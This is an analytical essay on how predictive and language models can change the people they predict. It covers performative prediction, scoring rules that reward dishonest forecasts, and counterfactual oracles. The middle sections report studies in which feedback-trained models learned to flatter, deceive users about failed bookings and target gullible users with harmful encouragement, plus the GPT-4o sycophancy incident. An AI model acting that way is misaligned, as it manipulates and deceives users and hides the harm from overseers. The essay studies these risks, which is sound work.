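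The steps toward the end point reveal more than the end point itself. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that two successive retraining steps are enough to measure a linear reaction. In the first population, the forecast rose by 0.18 and then by 0.072, and the ratio of the second rise to the first, 0.4, is the share of people who copy the model. This works only if nothing else is changing what people say during the same years.

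Hardt's main result is that retraining can recover what he calls a stable signal, a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even when the model's own influence is much larger. In the first population, this signal comes from the people who never consult the model. When clicks on a platform depend 90% on how highly the platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining eventually leads the platform to rank by quality, though closing 90% of the gap takes about 22 rounds.

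If the feedback is so strong that ordinary retraining would run away, the developer has to add a penalty on large predictions. The model then recovers the pattern of the signal but not its size, which is enough for ranking videos and not enough for stating a probability. The second population has no stable signal to recover, because everyone there depends on the model. For language models, then, a great deal turns on how much of what people write would stay the same whatever the models answered. (Models that train on their own output raise a related problem, in which fresh human text plays the part of the signal.)

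### A formula that markets came to fit

A stable reaction can also change. The Black–Scholes formula, published in 1973, gives a price for an option, a contract that lets its owner buy or sell a share later at a price fixed now. According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of the formula, option prices in Chicago at first differed considerably from it. Traders then began to carry sheets of prices computed from the formula, and they bought options priced below those values and sold options priced above them. By the mid-1980s, market prices closely matched the formula.

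After the stock market crash of October 1987, option prices departed from the formula again. The formula assumes that a share's volatility is constant, but options that protect against a large fall have since cost more than this assumption implies.

An economist who tested the formula in 1986 would have found strong support for it, but could not have told from the fit alone how much of that support came from traders using the formula. Falling trading costs in those years could also have improved the fit, because the formula assumes that trading costs nothing. But the later departure of prices from the formula suggests that a close fit can depend on people continuing to trust a theory, and that an event that is very unlikely under the theory can end that trust.

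### How far a predictor can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of influence that doesn't depend on whether the predictions are accurate. For every action open to a firm, such as every model it could deploy, they ask how far each person's behaviour would move and take the average over the population. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

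P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the population, z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the firm took action f, and "dist" is a distance measure suited to the question. Suppose the forecast in both populations is 0.5 and the developer could replace it with any other. By making the model always answer "disease", the developer could change the answers of 20% of people in the first population and 50% in the second. Performative power is therefore 0.2 and 0.5 respectively, although the forecasts are equally accurate.

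The measure describes what a firm could do, and it doesn't record a direction, so a strongly sycophantic chatbot could score high on it.

Hardt and colleagues use performative power to separate two ways a firm can reduce performative risk. It learns when it fits its model better to current data, and it steers when it changes people so that its loss on their data is lower. Steering in this sense includes any shift that makes people easier to predict, even toward a view the model didn't have before. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm can gain at most a constant times its performative power from steering, so a firm with no power can only learn. But a firm with power may still gain nothing from steering. In the first population, for example, 0.5 is already the best forecast by squared error. In the second population, retraining moves everyone to one answer even though no step aims at that.

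In their theoretical market, where people spend effort to obtain a favourable prediction, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms with interchangeable services can have none. This result is some reason to want competition among AI companies, but it may not apply to beliefs. Switching assistants frees a user from the first assistant's framing only if the second frames things differently, and the models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed often gave similar answers.

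### When an honest forecast loses points

Retraining takes the latest data as given, but a forecaster that understands its own influence and wants the highest score doesn't have to. Forecasters are usually rewarded with a proper scoring rule, under which they expect the best score when they report exactly what they believe. The logarithmic score is one such rule, and its negative is the loss that language models minimise in pretraining. But the guarantee that honest reporting is the best strategy assumes that the forecast can't affect the outcome.

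*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens without that assumption. Suppose that 60% of the independent people in the first population say "disease" instead of half, so that f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. The only honest forecast is then 60%, because it is the only one the forecaster would still believe after publishing it. Its expected squared error is 0.240. A forecaster who announces 80% expects 68% of people to say "disease" and so knows that the announcement is wrong. But the expected squared error is lower, at 0.232, because a more one-sided population is easier to predict.

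Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, the world can react to forecasts in such a way that only one forecast is honest and another scores better. If the reaction is a smooth one chosen at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly zero.

They also proved that, for a yes-or-no question under the quadratic score, the gap between report and belief is at most the steepest slope of the reaction multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. In the example this limit is 0.4 × 30 points, or 12 points, which matches the gap between the 80% report and the 68% belief. With the same slope and a different population, a forecaster could announce certainty while believing 80%, a gap of 20 points. So a forecaster with little influence can't gain much by misreporting, and the most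 trusted forecasters have the most room to do it.

Better scoring rules help only partly. For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that make the gap arbitrarily small if the strength of the reaction has a known limit. But any such rule has to penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than equal errors at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. No proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for questions with three or more outcomes. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between report and belief was 0.10.

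A safer method is to choose the report as if the outcome were already fixed, observe what happens, and repeat. Retraining does this, and ordinary training likewise leaves out the part of the gradient that would reward a model for its effect on the outcome. Under suitable conditions, the procedure leads to honest forecasts, but not necessarily good ones. In an example from the paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and readers' reactions make 10%, 60% and 90% all honest forecasts. Repeated retraining ends at 10% if it starts from 55%, and at 90% if it starts from 65%. The bank probably survives in the first case and probably fails in the second.

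### Medical models that stay accurate and do harm

The same problem can lead to deaths in medicine. Doctors use models to predict outcomes such as whether a patient will survive a year, and they sometimes withhold burdensome or scarce treatment from patients with a poor forecast. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, 2023) worked out when such a model harms patients and still passes the usual check.

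Suppose a hospital treats all patients with a certain cancer. Half have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survive. Without it, only 20% of the fast-growing group would survive. A new model learns both treated survival rates correctly, and the hospital decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Patients with fast-growing tumours are then no longer treated, and their survival rate drops to 20%.

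The usual check is discrimination, or how well a model separates patients who survive from those who die. Its standard measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. In this example the model appears to improve, with its AUC rising from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients it marked as hopeless have lost their treatment.

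Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, would reveal the harm here, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes for better or worse, because either the treatments stayed the same or they changed only where treatment has no effect.

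The protection lasts only until someone retrains the model. Trained on the new data, it would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and 20% of them would survive. The new model is calibrated before and after deployment, and deploying it changes nothing because its training data already reflected the harm. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

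A model can also look worse because it helps. If doctors give preventive drugs to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack and the drugs work, fewer of those patients have one, and the model's AUC falls. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (Kim, 2026) makes the same point about systems that infer a person's mental state. It recommends comparing predictions that nobody sees, predictions that people see but don't act on, and predictions that determine what happens next. Where withholding predictions is ethical, this comparison would separate detection from influence, which no accuracy score can do.

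### Answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose rewarding an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, only for predictions that no one reads. As a worst case, they assume the oracle is capable enough to manipulate its readers into anything. A random event occasionally erases an answer before anyone reads it. No person ever sees that answer, but an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. If the answer is not erased, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer.

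The oracle can therefore earn points only when nobody reads its answer. Under a proper scoring rule, its best strategy is to report what would happen if the answer went unread. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. For a company that would have made 6 on its own, the network predicts 6, and the actual profit after publication is 7.8. To be correct after publication, the prediction would have to be 10.5.

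So the design removes the incentive to steer, but the prediction still influences the outcome. Investors who read the prediction of 6 still raise the company's profit, which makes the prediction wrong about the world in which they read it. For some questions, people want this kind of prediction. A warning of what will happen if nobody reacts is useful because people can react to it.

The design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, which must be rare for it to be useful. The automatic scoring has to be safe from manipulation. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to carry out the treatment even when the answer has been erased, or there is nothing to score. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first could then base its answer on the effects of the second one's answer. *Counterfactual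 Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. The system's forecasts can then be only as good as that model's account of what happens when nobody reads the answer.

Neither design could score most of the answers chatbots give. An oracle can learn to predict a company's profit or the number of overdoses next year, but no later event can show whether "disease" was the right word for addiction.

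## Whether training rewards a model for changing its readers

In the scoring-rule example, a forecaster that understood its own influence did best by announcing 80%, although the only honest forecast was 60%. Whether a language model could learn to do something similar depends on what its training rewards. The 2023 argument about active inference made the strong claim that training can favour computations because they have made the world fit the model better. Pretraining on a fixed collection of text can't favour computations for that reason, as a short calculation shows, but some other ways of training and choosing models can, at least in part.

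### Two parts of the gradient

A training program improves a model by following the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Performative risk, the average loss on the data that a model's own deployment produces, is a sum over possible data points z:

PR(θ) = Σ p(z; θ) ℓ(z; θ)

Here p(z; θ) is the probability of z once the model with weights θ is in use, and ℓ is the loss on z. Both factors depend on the weights, so the product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

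∇PR(θ) = Σ p(z; θ) ∇ℓ(z; θ) + Σ ℓ(z; θ) ∇p(z; θ)

The fit term, the sum containing ∇ℓ, is how the loss would change if the model's predictions changed and the data stayed the same. The influence term, the sum containing ∇p, is how the loss would change if the data changed and the predictions stayed the same. Training that follows the influence term makes easily predicted data more common, and only this term rewards a model for its effect on people.

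For the forecaster, the share of people who say "disease" after a forecast p was f = 0.36 + 0.4p, and the expected squared error is f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p². The derivative of this error is the sum of the fit term, 2(p − f), and the influence term, 0.4(1 − 2p). At the honest forecast of 60%, the fit term is zero, so a program that uses only this term stops there. The influence term is −0.08, so a higher forecast would still lower the error. A program that used both terms would continue to 80%, where the fit term is 0.24 and the influence term is −0.24, so they cancel.

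Ordinary pretraining computes only the fit term. The developer collects the text before training starts, so adjusting the new model's weights cannot change it, and ∇p is zero. This is true even if an earlier model wrote or influenced much of the text, because the program is no longer adjusting the earlier model's weights. The new model may learn the disease explanation from such text, but the program does not strengthen anything in the new model for having spread the explanation.

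### What "consequence-blind" means

The term "consequence-blind" comes from *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023). A consequence-blind model chooses its outputs without regard to their effects. Pretraining is consequence-blind in theory, because the right prediction depends only on how likely the text is to appear in the training data.

People often confuse this property with two kinds of short-sightedness that pretraining does not produce. The first is ignoring the future. A model predicts the next chess move better if it works out how the opponent will reply. The second is computing only what helps predict the next token. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the results of computations at one word remain available at later words, and training adjusts those computations to be useful there too. For example, when a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it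 already retrieves the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

In informal experiments at the company Conjecture, researchers blocked this kind of preparation in four transformers and trained four ordinary ones for comparison. Blocking it reduced performance only minimally in the smallest models, which had 117 million weights, and by more in larger models, up to 1.5 billion weights. janus gives no figures and warns against treating these experiments as strong evidence.

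So a model can prepare for later words, but pretraining doesn't reward it for making those words easier to predict. Caspar Oesterheld, who led the work on scoring rules, illustrated this in a comment on the essay, using a toy model that predicts two items in a row. His point also applies to the addiction case. Suppose half of the training texts use "disease", always followed by the same word, and half use "habit", followed by one of eight equally common words. A well-trained model has an average loss of 1.73 over the two words. If it gave "disease" a probability of 90% instead of 50%, its own text would be more predictable, with an average surprisal of 0.53. But its training loss would rise to 2.24, because half of the training texts would still use "habit" and continue in eight different ways. In pretraining, the model is given the writer's actual words regardless of what it predicted, so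 training pushes the probability back to 50%.

The strong claim about selection therefore fails in pretraining, but a model can still influence its readers a good deal without being rewarded for it. A model that has learned to predict advertisements will write persuasive advertisements. Retraining can also amplify a small initial difference until everyone gives the same answer, even though no step computes the influence term, as happened in the population where everyone copied the model. janus points out that a consequence-blind training goal doesn't guarantee a consequence-blind model.

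### Selecting models by their results

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how the influence term can return without anyone adding it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a program's input data caused by the program itself. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The incentive to change users is "hidden" if it exists but the program does not act on it. The paper introduces two small tests to find out which training methods keep the incentive hidden.

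In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. The intended answer is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per round, while always predicting 0.51 for the first and zero for the second gives about 1.26. The program's first prediction is slightly less accurate, but it reduces the next round's loss by more than that because it changes the data.

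Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many programs train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Each program's gradient still left out the influence term. But any program that happened to drift above 0.5 had lower losses, so the selection step copied its weights. The method often failed the test with large populations, which are more likely to contain such a program.

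The other test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting pays more for each player but both do better if both cooperate. The program's opponent is its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A program trained only on the current round's reward should therefore always defect, and simple learners did. Population-based training again led many programs to cooperate. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each move's value, also led to cooperation, although it involved no selection and ignored future rewards. In three of five runs, the Q-learning program kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for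 a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its estimates therefore mixed the effects of the current and previous moves.

These results are relevant to online learning, in which a system keeps updating on data from its own use. Each plain gradient step still treats the latest data as fixed, and the simple learners in both tests passed even though their data depended on their earlier outputs. Online learning by itself mainly shortens the delay between an effect and the next update. The influence term returns when another part of the method, such as selection or a running estimate of value, credits the weights with results from later rounds.

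Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Several programs train in separate copies of the same environment and move to another copy after every step. If a program gives up reward to improve its environment, a competitor gets the benefit. With swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without selection, although programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were only ten of them and selection followed every step.

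Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service where showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users visited more often when the top article interested them more. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At accuracies above 60%, it caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues built the effect of articles on users into the simulation, so the results can't show how large the effect is on real platforms, but they do suggest that selection for accuracy can amplify it.

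AI companies also select among models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tries promising candidates on a small number of users and looks at those users' ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Selecting on users' reactions can favour a model for how it has changed those users, which selecting on a fixed set of exam questions does not do.

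Such a test is much less able to reward a model for changing society. Suppose a candidate persuades its test users that addiction is a disease, and they spread the idea to everyone else, including the comparison group. Reactions then shift in both groups, so the candidate gains little advantage over its rival. The shared society works rather like context swapping. Selection across yearly generations of models could in principle reward such slow effects, but it happens rarely and involves very few models, whereas population-based training failed the tests most often when populations were large and selection was frequent.

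### Predictors that take their influence into account

A model might also begin to choose answers for their effects without being rewarded for it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) points out that training on a fixed dataset gives no incentive either way. The model's predictions don't change the text it is predicting, so a model that ignores its influence and one that accounts for it can have exactly the same loss. Which kind of model results depends on how it generalizes to new situations, such as a question about next year from people who will act on the answer. Training texts also contain many examples of people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, so the model could have learned to do the same.

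Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores where such reasoning could lead. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarizes its subject as a forecasting system that is supposed to maximize accuracy and ends up interfering with the world in unintended ways. One problem is self-fulfilling answers ("If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise"), and another is a push toward a world that is easier to predict.

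A predictor could come to choose a self-fulfilling answer even if nobody gave it a preference for that outcome. Suppose investors trust a forecasting system so much that prices rise 80% of the time after it forecasts a rise and fall 95% of the time after it forecasts a fall, because frightened investors act faster than hopeful ones. Prices then depend partly on the forecast. If the system chooses the forecast with the higher expected accuracy, it will forecast a fall, and its record will look excellent.

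The system doesn't need a detailed understanding of itself to make this kind of choice. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a belief in "superpredictors" could be enough, even for a predictor with only a rough outside view of itself. For example, a model might learn from financial history that a famous forecaster's announcements usually come true. If it then grouped its own answers with that forecaster's, it could give a bold forecast more weight simply because it was about to announce it.

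Hubinger and co-authors expect a predictor that maximizes accuracy by influencing its readers to prefer outcomes that are stable and hard to avoid. They note that highly predictable worlds are generally not good ones, since living people are harder to predict than dead people. Readers might refuse to act on a forecast that looked terrible, but the predictor would then favour predictable futures that only look good. Even an unwelcome forecast would sometimes come true. For example, each investor who hears that prices will fall is better off selling, which pushes prices down. *Conditioning Predictive Models* presents models that maximize accuracy as a plausible and dangerous possibility, without assuming that models will generally do so.

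Pretraining should remove a tendency to change readers if the tendency operates during pretraining, because a model that shifts its predictions away from the most likely text has a higher loss. But if the tendency appears only when the model's answer can affect the outcome, the pretraining loss neither creates nor removes it, because that situation never occurs in pretraining.

Evidence on whether models recognize their own role is thinner. In 2023 janus reported that larger pretrained models often start treating the text they are writing as the output of a language model, because the text drifts away from ordinary human writing. A commenter doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration, and janus replied that a group of students was working on measurements. Even if janus is right, recognizing text as machine-written is only a first step toward predicting how it will affect readers.

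*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests asking the model to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, as a counterfactual oracle does. But other predictors might still forecast that answer, and people might act on those forecasts. It concludes that the model should predict only worlds without any powerful AI systems, which is a severe restriction. Asking only about the past would also help, provided the model correctly infers that it is not in the past.

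### Training on people's reactions

Post-training changes the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer y to a request x, the answer receives a score r, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest version moves the weights in the direction

E[r ∇ln π(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to its answer. This has the form of the influence term, with a reward to increase in place of a loss to reduce, because the model now produces the data on which its training depends. If the score comes from a reader, then everything the answer does to that reader before the score arrives can affect the result. The program doesn't need any description of how the reader was changed.

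*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what such training rewards when people's preferences can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. If the system does nothing, his preferences stay the same. Showing him conspiracy theories earns a total of −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximizes the sum of his scores over three or more steps will convert him.

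Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist, it would also keep him from ever changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again each year what he wants might not help, because the system has kept him wanting more of the same.

Shorter periods don't reliably solve the problem either. They remove the reward for slow conversions like Bob's, but they can leave out long-term costs. A recommender that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait makes users distrust its recommendations later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of their proposals permits only behaviour that leaves a person at least as well off as they would be without the system, by the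 standards of every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option certain to meet that requirement.

They compare the usual post-training of language models to an objective based on a person's final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it. Flattery or a confident tone can therefore influence the rater and raise the rating.

### Models that learned to please susceptible users

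Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this in simulated conversations. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, a training method called KTO made answers like the approved ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely.

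The conversations covered four situations, and the model learned harmful behaviour in all of them within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence. When a flight booking failed, it told users the booking had succeeded. It left out the drawbacks of harmful choices users were considering, because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and then gave better ratings. On political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever position the user's wording suggested, however extreme.

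All simulated users in those runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users rewarding it. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It targeted them even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it must have used other cues.

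The remedies tested were only partly effective. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the models often scored no worse than before training. The model trained with a group of users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original.

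The experiment shows that approval training can teach a model to treat people differently according to how they react. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because the users were simulated and the researchers designed their reactions. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, was too unstable to increase harm further. The same behaviours appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models as well as in Llama, including a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion weights.

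OpenAI encountered a related problem with real users after it released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

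The update had done well in the usual checks, and people who tried it in a small comparison liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and went by the users' response. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The company could correct the change quickly because it noticed it within days, but a change confined to 2% of users would have been harder to notice.

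In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help where flattery eventually disappoints people, as clickbait does. But if users come to like what the model has taught them to like, as in the case of Bob, rewarding long-term satisfaction could strengthen the incentive to change them.

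### Rewarding approval and rewarding the spread of a view

The training experiments with simulated users, like the GPT-4o update, involved rewards for approval. None of them rewarded a model for getting more people to share its worldview. In the political conversations, the model adapted to each user, giving opposite answers to users with opposite opinions. In the advice and booking conversations, the model did change what people decided, but toward whichever decisions led to better ratings. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service comes closer to spreading a view, because users' interests moved toward the topics it showed them. But the program did better when users were easier to predict, whatever their interests were.

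Rewards for approval can still turn into rewards for spreading a view under some conditions. Suppose 60% of users think of addiction as a disease and 40% as a habit. Users approve 90% of the time when an answer matches their view and 40% of the time when it doesn't. A model that can recognize each user's view does best by repeating it, which earns 90% approval, so it gains nothing by changing anyone's mind.

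If the model has to give everyone the same answer, "disease" gets 70% approval and "habit" 60%, so training will favour "disease" even if the model began with "habit". Each user who then switches from "habit" to "disease" becomes 50 percentage points more likely to approve of later answers. If the training program credits the model with those later ratings, it rewards persuasion. If it counts only the rating of the current answer, some users may still switch, but the model gets no extra reward for persuading them.

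In this example, the model first adapts to the majority and then steers the minority toward the view that most raters already liked. That view isn't necessarily the one the model learned in pretraining. Paid raters could have a similar effect. As Williams and colleagues note, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on average across annotators. If those annotators prefer the same framing, the model may learn to use it with millions of people who had no part in the ratings.

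## What a model holds fixed and what it adjusts

A model can spread a framing that annotators happen to prefer only if it gives much the same account to everyone who asks, and keeps giving it when users or documents disagree. A view that changes slowly in response to evidence can still reach many readers before it changes, so it need not be a fixed prior, which no evidence could change. Current models have default views that researchers can measure, but these vary a good deal with the wording and language of the question, who seems to be asking, and what a web search turns up.

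### Political questionnaires

Researchers usually measure a model's politics by giving it a questionnaire written for people. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the 62-item Political Compass Test, 25 items from a Pew Research Center political typology, and 1,540 items from Pew's opinion surveys. All six models leaned left on all three. On the survey items, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 57–63% of the time, and 70–77% of the time on the 500 items that divide the parties most.

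Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence before each question saying that the asker was a conservative Republican. The share of the 500 items on which the models were closer to Democrats fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%. By their main measure of distance, the models moved eight times as far right for the conservative as they moved left for the progressive.

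Their explanation is that the models already answer the plain question as though someone on the left had asked it. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their answers. On 75% of 30 strongly partisan items, they also identified the Democrats' answer as the one the asker wanted to hear. The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model might name the answer it was about to give anyway. Some of the eightfold difference is also a ceiling effect, because a model that already gives the Democrats' answer on three-quarters of the items has little room to move further left.

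The left lean still matters for steering because people who say nothing about their politics get it by default. But a model that changes sides when a user mentions a party is not steering that user toward its default. On political questions, at least, any steering should be strongest among people the model has no information about.

Mazeika and co-authors looked for something deeper than survey answers in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, involving such things as money and human lives, and tested whether one scale of value could explain all the choices. On their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and a model picks x over y with probability

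Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should pick x 84% of the time. Arbitrary choices would fit no such scale. The larger models' choices fitted well and seldom went in circles, which Mazeika and co-authors took as a sign that value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values were disturbing, as GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth many times more than lives in others.

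Critics doubt that such choices reveal anything so stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to value surveys change considerably with the format of the question. They also argued that forcing a choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it would have picked a neutral option. If a model leaned slightly but consistently one way in forced choices, a utility scale would fit those choices very well. Finding out whether it leans the same way when a user asks for help with an essay on foreign aid requires a different test.

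### The same request in sixteen languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested what models write when they aren't given a list of answers to choose from. Each of 11 models wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones on each of 14 topics in each of 16 languages, nearly 74,000 passages in all. A simple classifier learned to tell a model's own "for" passages from its own "against" passages, and then placed the neutral ones on the line between them. The average position of the neutral passages, called the neutral point, shows which side they resemble more, without anyone having to decide where the political centre is.

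Most of the variation in the neutral point (88%) was among the ten neutral passages for the same model, language and topic, which differed in genre, emphasis and wording. The other 12% followed a pattern. Of that patterned variation, 62% was related to the language of the prompt, 26% to the topic and only 12% to the model. No language had a fixed lean across topics. Two languages that differed widely on democracy could be close on another topic, or vice versa.

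We can learn very little about a model's default view from a single answer. The default can still do harm, because over millions of requests the differences in wording largely cancel out and a steady tilt remains. A tilt too small for any individual reader to detect could still reach a whole population.

The tilt was also similar across companies. Amayuelas and colleagues could predict each model's pattern across languages and topics from the average of the other ten, with a correlation of 0.61, or about 0.9 after correcting for noise. Greek speakers who switch to another company's chatbot would therefore see much the same tilt, though it might differ from the one Thai speakers see. Some of the shared pattern may come from the translator's word choices, because all 11 models received the same translated prompts. The scores also matched human ratings only weakly for individual passages (correlations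 of 0.31–0.37), though better for topic averages (0.51–0.77).

A smaller test, *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), also found that changing the language was the most effective way tested to shift a model's position. Across nine models and 24 issues, the position stayed the same under every kind of prompt in 118 of 216 cases (55%), which makes it stable enough in those cases to reach most users unchanged. Grok-3-mini changed its position on five issues, but a Mistral model did so on 19.

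### Whether rival models give the same answers

If companies' models disagreed, their influences would partly cancel out. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Artificial Hivemind* that models are remarkably alike. They collected 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, and had each model answer each request 50 times. They measured similarity by comparing the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical texts score 1, and answers from different models to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by competitors in different countries, used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

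Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these numbers mean little without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired answers as a reference, which scored 0.1 to 0.2, but answers to unrelated requests share neither topic nor format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. So some of the similarity is real, but nobody has measured how similar different people's answers would be.

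The best-known example in the dispute is a request for a metaphor about time. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example exaggerates the general problem. Models can also share a metaphor without sharing a worldview, so the survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, in which eight models agreed on about half of the positions, is more relevant.

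Rival models seem to resemble each other less on recent news, which they have to look up, than on questions they answer from training, such as what addiction is. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November 2026 election, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared less than a tenth of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, while Claude cited mainly news and almost never a government or campaign site. Different sources can still lead to the same conclusion, however.

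### Training text, developers' rules and Grok

Some of a model's default views come from the text it learned to predict. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* treats the way a model's stance varies with the language used as a sign of this, since the Greek and English webs cover different events from different angles. Post-training then changes those views. Amayuelas and colleagues cite Faulborn and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left.

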